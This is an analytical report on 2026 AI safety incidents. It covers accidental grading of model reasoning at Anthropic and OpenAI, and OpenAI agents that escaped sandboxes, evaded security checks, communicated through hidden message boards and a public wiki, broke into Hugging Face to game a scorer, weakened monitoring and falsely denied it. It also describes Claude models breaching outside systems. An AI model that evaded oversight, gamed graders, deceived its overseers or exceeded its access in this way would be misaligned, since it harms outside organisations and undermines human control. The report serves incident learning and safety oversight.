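In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each disclosed that they had accidentally graded their models' reasoning during training. Neither company found any resulting harm. But Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before, and it reported another case in August.

### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

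Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or monitoring software can read it. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt (an "episode"), and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a simple program that checks the answer or another language model that reads a transcript.

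The reasoning is worth protecting because models often write in it that they are about to cheat. OpenAI told a model to make unfinished programs pass a set of tests. A monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests.

Grading a model's reasoning could make it less useful for detecting cheating. Suppose a model can't find a bug, so it deletes the test that keeps failing. In one attempt, it writes in its reasoning that it will delete the test, and the grader gives it 2 out of 10. In another, it deletes the test without comment, and the grader misses this and gives it 9. Training then favours the second attempt, so a developer who wanted less cheating may get the same amount with less warning of it in the reasoning.

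Accidental grading is a small failure that does no visible harm and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, as running out of linen does for a nurse. If a model's reasoning becomes less candid as a result, its transcripts may even look better than before. A company will therefore probably find the problem only if somebody checks what the grader has access to.

### Anthropic's errors

The researcher Alex Mallen traced the early cases for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The table adds the case from August.

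| Claude models | What went wrong | Share of episodes | Where Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid grading the reasoning | – | Pilot risk report, October 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% | Opus 4.6 system card |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error in three kinds of task | About 8% for Mythos Preview | Risk update, April 2026 |
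| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards | At least 2.7% | Risk report, August 2026 |

The Opus 4 case arose more from confusion about policy than from a bug. Anthropic (2025) had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review its risk report on the model, and Mallen credits both organizations with clearing up the confusion. By April 2026 the policy was clear. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company does not train against its models' reasoning, and lists two exceptions, a filter with access to the reasoning in some transcripts from older models and the error that affected about 8% of episodes.

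That error exposed the reasoning in office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic did not say when it discovered the error. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, six weeks before the company disclosed the error on April 7. It is unclear whether anyone knew about the error during those weeks.

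Anthropic was already reviewing tasks before training for ways a model could cheat and for instructions that didn't match the rewards. During training, it monitored episodes for bad behavior, and a key part of this monitoring caught about 90% of realistic examples of cheating in a trial. But as Anthropic describes them, these checks were aimed at the tasks and the model's behavior, so even if they all worked perfectly, they could miss a grader with access to text it wasn't supposed to have. The FAA's reviewers at Washington had a similar blind spot when they checked close encounters for broken rules.

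### What the repetition shows

Mallen argues that after noticing the tiny error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent similar errors. Because the larger error later affected Mythos Preview, Mallen concludes that the process was inadequate.

The word "repeatedly" may wrongly suggest that Anthropic fixed one technical error and then introduced the other. Both affected Opus 4.6, so the larger error may already have been there when Anthropic found the smaller one. This makes the failure to find it look worse in one respect, since a thorough search of the same model's training should have turned up an error hundreds of times as common. If Anthropic repaired only the part of the training that had leaked, that was first-order problem solving. Without dates, though, nobody outside the company can tell how much time Anthropic had to search before it trained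 Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors would have taken one person about two weeks. These are guesses by people who have not seen Anthropic's systems. But the arithmetic is simple for one of their suggestions, which is to check 100 random samples of exactly what the grader receives.

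| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A short check would almost certainly have caught the larger error, provided that the person reading the samples knew what to look for, but it would nearly always have missed the smaller one. For a bug confined to one kind of task, taking one sample from every task environment would often be quicker than sampling at random. Mallen also suggests an automatic test in which software changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

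Mallen also guesses that this kept happening because many teams probably build training tasks in parallel, any of them can make the mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.

Mallen worries more about future models. A company relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe, and an undetected training mistake can make those tests misleading. For example, a model accidentally trained on material resembling its safety tests might behave well only when it recognizes a test. As AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, people will check less of it themselves, and errors that are embarrassing now could become fatal.

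Mallen treats accidental grading as a precursor of something much more serious, with poor control over training as the shared cause. The claim is plausible but broad, since almost any software bug could count as poor control. Mallen also concedes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading its models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts of its safety plan it considers more important.

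The August report strengthens Mallen's case somewhat. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said new controls were meant to bring this below 0.1%. It also reported that a bug in the training data had taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behavior that the model was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught that bug during training.

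Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, two months after the company disclosed the 8% error. Large models take a long time to train, so some of the accidental grading may have happened before Anthropic began fixing the earlier problem. If it all happened afterwards, the company had learned much less from that problem. The fall from 8% to 2.7% isn't clear evidence of improvement, because 2.7% is a minimum.

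### OpenAI's search of its past training

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally graded model reasoning. It had built a system that automatically detects such grading and run it over past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, some graders had access to the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI put the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of episodes, but it was not clear whether this meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one portion of it.

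OpenAI then looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that had access to the reasoning with the scores of graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access did when OpenAI worded their instructions slightly differently.
- It tracked a "monitorability score", a measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
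- It deliberately graded the reasoning in a set of experiments. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change much.

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. In a post on X that traeai quotes, the company said it was improving real-time detection, safeguards against accidental grading, stress tests of monitorability, and its internal guidance and checks. Detection during training is the most valuable of these, because a company that discovers the problem in an old run may already have released the model and used its output to train the next one.

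### How far Redwood accepted the evidence

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its analysis and, after Redwood commented, added answers to the most important questions. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. News of the accidental grading alone would have made the reviewer more concerned about the models' risk, and OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that added concern.

The remaining 20% is mostly about rare statements. Redwood Research supposes that a model's reasoning mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader marks it down each time. That would be 15 episodes in every million (0.1% of 1.5%), though the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning. The monitorability score would not fall, and the graders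 would still agree nearly all the time.

The comparison of graders is not sensitive enough to rule this out. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3% of episodes merely because of how OpenAI worded their instructions, and a further difference of 1% would be hard to detect against that variation. A small percentage of the run can still be a lot of training. The reviewer guessed that the full run might have involved ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text a model processes). On that guess, 1.5% of the run is 150 billion tokens, and 1% of those is 1.5 billion. The reviewer thought even this reduced amount could be more reinforcement learning than researchers had used in almost any study of how quickly grading damages a model's reasoning.

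OpenAI's experiments partly address this objection, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed such admissions at about 3%, and thought this suppression was unlikely to make these particular models much more dangerous. A model that tried to do damage would probably still reveal its plan in its reasoning. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

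The conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI, because several of the company's reassurances rested on evidence it did not share. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence.

Anthropic offered less evidence about its own error. It said that the error had plausibly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that it didn't know how much. It did run general tests of the model's reasoning. In one, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at mathematics, which suggests that it wasn't writing in a hidden code. In another, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because it had also affected Opus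 4.6. Mythos Preview's much greater capability may be enough to explain it.

Later results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a test in which the model must follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than other earlier Claude models. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Accidental grading could have contributed to the result, but so could a general improvement at following instructions.

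Even if a company never graded reasoning by accident, its models' reasoning might not stay candid. Companies train new models partly on the output of old ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that an earlier error distorted. Grading only the final answers can also change how a model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, suspects that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading is not the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, which graders are supposed to score.

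### Whether one company's disclosure led the other to look

OpenAI's disclosure came about a month after Anthropic's, but no known statement from OpenAI establishes that one prompted the other. OpenAI may well have started the work before Anthropic's disclosure, since a month is a short time to build a detector, scan old training runs, retrain a model and run several experiments. Anthropic's disclosure could still have encouraged OpenAI to publish.

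A separate set of failures, in which models got out of their test environments, provides better evidence of influence in the other direction. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic's earliest incident had happened in April. The timing suggests that Anthropic learned where to look from OpenAI, though only after its own checks had found nothing for about three months.

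Outsiders can't easily tell which company is doing better. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Mallen's article praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI's record looked clean because nobody had yet reported a problem, much as a hospital unit can look safe because its nurses don't admit mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi wrote that the August disclosures slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as these but had not expected the company to reveal them all.

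### No harm found, and a process that failed

When a company discovers that it has graded a model's reasoning, it can investigate whether this harmed the model and why nobody stopped the error. OpenAI's experiments tested only for effects on the model. Even if they had shown with certainty that GPT-5.4 Thinking was unaffected, OpenAI would still have trained several models in a way it meant to avoid. The effect may have been slight because the reasoning happened to have little influence on the scores of the graders that had access to it, and it might influence future graders more.

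NASA confused these questions in 1983. After hearing that the shuttle's tiles had been repaired, it closed its case on the foam that had come off the tank. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done quite the same. OpenAI tested for harm and also built a detector for accidental grading. Anthropic wrote that its errors in developing Mythos Preview, which were not limited to the grading, posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

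That is a fair description of the harm and the process, but if the leak in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from training after April, Anthropic had still learned only part of the lesson. The 0.1% target gives outsiders something definite to check. To know whether it has met the target, Anthropic will need to examine thousands of random samples from each training run or automatically test every environment before using it.

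## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: some warnings used, others missed

Accidental grading was a mistake in how OpenAI trained its models. During the same months, the company was running many models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, and some did things nobody had asked for. In one case, staff noticed early, stopped using the model and changed it before using it again. In another, several groups of staff saw parts of the problem over six weeks, but OpenAI connected these observations only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

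### A pause that led to changes

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI was allowing limited internal use under monitoring. During this use, the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes two of the failures. In one, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. In the other failure, the model tried to obtain other systems' private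 solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it had done so.

Neither failure seems to have done much harm, though OpenAI couldn't fully undo the first. It quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. It reports, without giving figures, that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is the most important claim in the account, because a model trained against a past failure might learn to avoid only that failure.

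The company also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this. That could help with the Slack instruction, if the model had lost track of it, but would not obviously help with the security check, since the model recognized what it was getting around. The account doesn't mention the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, which already ranked a direct instruction from the user above instructions found in task materials. So outsiders can't tell whether training had failed to teach this rule or the company had never tested it in a case like this one.

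OpenAI's older controls mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. So the company built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of steps and can pause the task. The user, who knows the task but also wants it finished, then examines what happened and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. This was a near miss because only the timeout prevented the shutdown, so the low rating makes sense only if the shutdown would have done little damage.

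The number of replays matters too. If the replays included 30 serious actions, a monitor that misses one in 20 would still catch them all about 21% of the time. OpenAI also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so a harder test would use situations the designers had never seen.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It was also adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. That is sensible because people who get too many false alarms stop reading them, but each adjustment could remove an alarm that matters. Repeating the replays after every change would be an easy way to check for this.

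OpenAI concluded that the experience supported "iterative deployment", in which it gives a few people access first and fixes the problems they find before giving access to more. It argued that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. Limited use did reveal failures that the tests had missed, so the case partly supports this conclusion. But OpenAI might have found the same failures by running longer tests before anyone used the model, and building such tests was part of its response. Whether iterative deployment would help with a much more dangerous model is a separate question.

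Iterative deployment also depends on people noticing what goes wrong. That was easy in this case because the model posted in public and its messages to the user described what it was doing. Zvi welcomed this openness, but pointed out that models might also be escaping for other reasons without anyone finding out.

On the day OpenAI published its account, its security staff found evidence linking the company's agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

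### Six weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on August 26, describe the weeks before the breach.

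| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed examples of both |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of an internal software service | Security staff opened an incident, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service |
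| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | – |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nothing; it did not know |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; it did not know |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| July 19–21 | A security tool raised another alert | Stopped the test, connected its agents to the breach and disclosed this publicly |

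The events in May were precursors of the breach in the strict sense, because they shared a cause with it. In both cases, persistent agents that could not do a task looked for help they weren't supposed to have. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first left the messages when stuck on training tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. ExploitGym also included tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

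The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts it among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision to let the test continue may have looked reasonable at the time. ExploitGym is supposed to make agents attack things, so suspicious network traffic would not have been surprising. It is also unclear how many similar alerts on-call staff were receiving, or how many turned out to be harmless. But staff had also found that agents were using an internal service to communicate in a way nobody had planned.

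Unlike the messages, the outage a week later interrupted people's work, and it got a much stronger response. Security staff found that somebody or something had taken over the service with an administrator's powers. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was more than a workaround, because it removed a weakness that could have caused further trouble, but it did not address why the agents had gone looking for the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to delete the messages, so the message board disappeared without anyone having treated it as a problem.

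The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen messages between agents in late May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to the board eight days before the response. OpenAI does not explain why this information didn't reach the response leaders. It suggests that the behavior did not fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it took knowledge from several specialist teams. For example, a security engineer might see a compromised server and repair it, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might see odd model behavior and write it up in a paper later.

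This differs from what happened at Washington, where the controllers understood the danger and asked for a change they had no power to make. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI understood how serious the messages were and lost an argument about them. But OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew, and anyone who raised concerns might describe these weeks differently.

### Learning in one part of the company

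During roughly the same weeks, OpenAI was responding to the failures of its long-running model. By the time it resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, it had probably restored access to that model with the new monitor in place. The company had also built software that checks models' chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, and was using it on most internal coding work and many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

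So OpenAI had learned that persistent models need monitoring throughout a task, but had not applied the lesson everywhere it ran such models. It had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents that its own staff used. In an automated test, there was no user waiting for the result who might notice that an agent had strayed from its task. Similarly, the railroad team had corrected confusing terminology at one terminal but not at the others.

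The company says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of failure. Earlier detection would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June the test continued even though OpenAI had two weeks' warning.

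Missing these warnings may also have made the later failure more likely. OpenAI trained the model that led the break-in while agents could use the first message board. The company found that unauthorized ways of communicating had appeared during training, that the training had reinforced them, and that this probably made a message board more likely during the test. Some agents had also earned rewards after cheating or tampering with their environment. If staff had stopped the behavior in May, they might have removed part of the cause of the breach. In the space shuttle, by contrast, an eroded O-ring on one flight did not weaken the O-rings on the next.

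### Who can stop a run

OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its shorter post says they "should have". The post's wording is the fuller admission because it implies that staff had enough information to act.

OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

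The new rule resembles the one on Toyota's assembly line. On June 27, staff asked whether they needed to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false to continue the test, and it was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August. If it had classed agents' messages as minor, the test could have continued under the new rule too.

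The rules on restarting may matter more. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July but resumed them within about two days, before it understood what the agents had been doing. Desai and Madsen found that launch organizations learned better at a slower pace after a failure, and this applies fairly well here. A rule naming who could approve a restart would not have been enough if that person had also never heard of the message board. Approval would need to depend on an explanation of the agents' behavior as well as a repaired server.

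False alarms are the main threat to the 30-minute rule. Controllers at Washington's airport had grown used to them, and if OpenAI's staff receive several a night, they will learn to find reasons to dismiss alerts quickly. The company could guard against this by having a sample of dismissed alerts checked each month, ideally by people who weren't on call.

OpenAI also shut down the model that had led the break-in, paused some training on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. These sacrifices are stronger evidence that it took the incident seriously than a new procedure would be, because a company can announce a procedure while giving up little.

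### Doubts about the explanation

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of July 7 to 13. The organizations had unusually good access, receiving about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But the study period began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the response to the outage. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

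METR and Redwood also explained the agents' motives somewhat differently from OpenAI, which described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The outside reviewers found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make it accept those answers as genuine. OpenAI's post describes this too, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it still affects what a company would do next. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were after the answers, but if they were worried about the scorer, the company would have to look harder at what its training rewards.

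Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. This omission matters because the wording of a task can affect how far an agent will go to complete it. After the incident, OpenAI found that the customer version of its software, with the standard instructions, could cut attempts to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. If so, the instructions in the original test may have been an important cause of the incident.

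According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), many security specialists thought basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, replied that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had also improved faster than it expected. Better controls would probably have stopped these agents, but a more capable model might get past the same controls. A company that corrected only its security would therefore still have a model inclined to look for ways around it.

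### The wiki

In early September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed another episode. They had found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on public websites, nearly all on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how agents used the wiki to pass each other answers to timed research tasks. The agents began doing this on May 24. In June a volunteer moderator noticed and started deleting the posts, and agents created backup pages.

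On June 21, somebody using OpenAI's network browsed the wiki, apparently by hand. The posts stopped the next day. This suggests that people at OpenAI had discovered the problem and ended it, although the researchers could see only network addresses, not who was using them. If so, somebody at the company already knew that agents were communicating through an outside website when, less than a week later, the on-call staff traced the June 27 alert to a message board inside the company. Fortune (2026) also notes that the two cases closely resembled each other.

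OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the researchers published their report. It said it had treated the wiki activity as another example of misalignment (behavior its developers had not wanted) of a kind already described in its research. It had historically handled misalignment as a research question and written about it in technical documents, but it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it almost at once.

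NASA had likewise paid less attention to foam strikes because they were familiar. OpenAI knew that models sometimes misbehave in this way, so it grouped the wiki episode with earlier examples. It could equally have been alarmed, because behavior known from research papers had now occurred on somebody else's website. The company later accepted that its distinction between research and security was getting harder to maintain.

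How long OpenAI kept quiet is also disputed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the episode weeks earlier and had kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. Gizmodo notes that Reuters relied partly on two anonymous sources. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that does not settle when its leaders knew.

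### Six days to disclose, months to discover

On September 16, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six more cases, the earliest from the previous October. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will publish it within 12 business days.
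- If it needs a larger investigation, usually because it is complex and involves other organizations, OpenAI will take longer.

An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will favor openness even when it's unsure how significant a case is. But legal and security obligations can delay the release of details, and the cases that matter most to outsiders are likely to go on the track that has no fixed deadline.

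The procedure might have brought out the wiki episode sooner, because staff would no longer have had to call it a security incident before considering disclosure. It would have helped less with cases that nobody had found. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent made an unauthorized payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26. The company did not find out until September, so a deadline of six business days would have made little difference to the wallet's owner.

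OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases critical. In one, an agent got around access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned more than once whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently treat the behavior as a problem and marked some of the agent's answers correct. In the other critical case, an agent looking up public data got into an organization's internal systems. These cases only loosely fit the idea of a small failure, because OpenAI could easily withstand the consequences but the organizations whose systems its agents had entered might not have considered them small.

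The cases may cluster in May and June because OpenAI later blocked models from using the live internet during training and tests, and extended its monitoring to all such work. But if cases take two or three months to come to light, many from August and September would not yet be on an October list. The count also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its old records.

On October 6, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in a test. OpenAI published the case by October 16, so it took at most ten days to find, assess and disclose it. That was much faster than in the June cases, although one quick disclosure doesn't show how many other cases remain undiscovered.

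On October 20, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. These cases are worrying because much of OpenAI's response to the earlier failures was to add monitoring. OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, which was better than settling on a convenient one.

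### Reporting near misses to governments

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and sooner if somebody is at imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's emergency services office testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The messages in May and the alert in June were much less serious than a break-in at another company, so they fell well below the threshold too.

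OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway and has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Stricter rules would also apply to its competitors, so the request may be partly self-interested, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

A tougher reporting rule alone would not spread the lessons. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though the state may share them with other government bodies. OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the rules may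 not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, wants governments to require reporting of near misses and to have the rules cover what models do during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of events that are serious enough, rules on which records developers must keep, and checks that companies make the fixes they promise. Covering internal tests is essential for the Hugging Face case, because a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered any of the events between May and July.

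Any such rule needs a definition of a near miss. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that includes one. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" falls short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

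Under these definitions, the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May would probably count as a full incident, and a failed attempt on May 8, which OpenAI also describes, would be a near miss. A company following the guidance could have warned the government more than six weeks before the breach if its staff had recognised what they had seen. But a duty to report does not help with events nobody has noticed. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

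The number of reports could also become a problem. Suppose a company runs ten million training and test episodes a month, and an agent tries to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000. That company alone would have 1,000 near misses a month. England's hospitals already receive more reports than anyone can investigate, and regulators with few AI specialists would do no better. They might learn more by requiring monthly counts of routine attempts, and full reports only when an agent succeeds, tries something new, or communicates with agents it should not be able to reach.

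Companies also have reason to fear candid reports. Hoefer observes that such a report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when. The concern is practical, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in August. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and honest reports. Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes mostly helps individual pilots, whereas a safe harbor for AI would protect a company with far more money at stake. If it covered serious breaches as well as near misses, a company could file a report mainly to escape the consequences. Governments would therefore need to exclude the most harmful events, as the FAA does with accidents and crimes.

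## Whether handling minor AI failures prepares a team for serious ones

AI companies have plenty of minor failures to practise on, and the best argument for doing so is that real failures reveal what tests miss. OpenAI's tests had not caught a model that would leave its sandbox to post benchmark results. In dealing with that failure, the staff built new tests and a monitor that they could use again. A team that has handled several such failures should also get better at telling which anomalies matter, and at stopping a run without first arguing over who may stop it.

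Before a minor failure can protect anyone from a serious one, four things have to be true:

- somebody notices the minor failure,
- it shares a cause with the serious one,
- the fix still works on the next model, and
- the people and routines that learned from it are still there when the company needs them.

If each of these held 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of minor failures would protect somebody (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That rate could be acceptable for a company with hundreds of minor failures, but the company would be in much more trouble if the failures it missed were always of the same kind.

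### What Anthropic already knew

In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had got into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

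In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that deliberately examine new packages, but one of the systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter the firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

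Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and also found recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It described the incidents as more serious instances of behavior already reported in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In a simulated business, Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way to doing it, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. The earliest incident happened in January, before either system card was published, so neither example could have warned anyone about it. But examples like these could have led Anthropic to examine Mythos 5 more closely.

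The earlier knowledge seems to have made little difference here. Until it investigated the incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs. It had also never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules.

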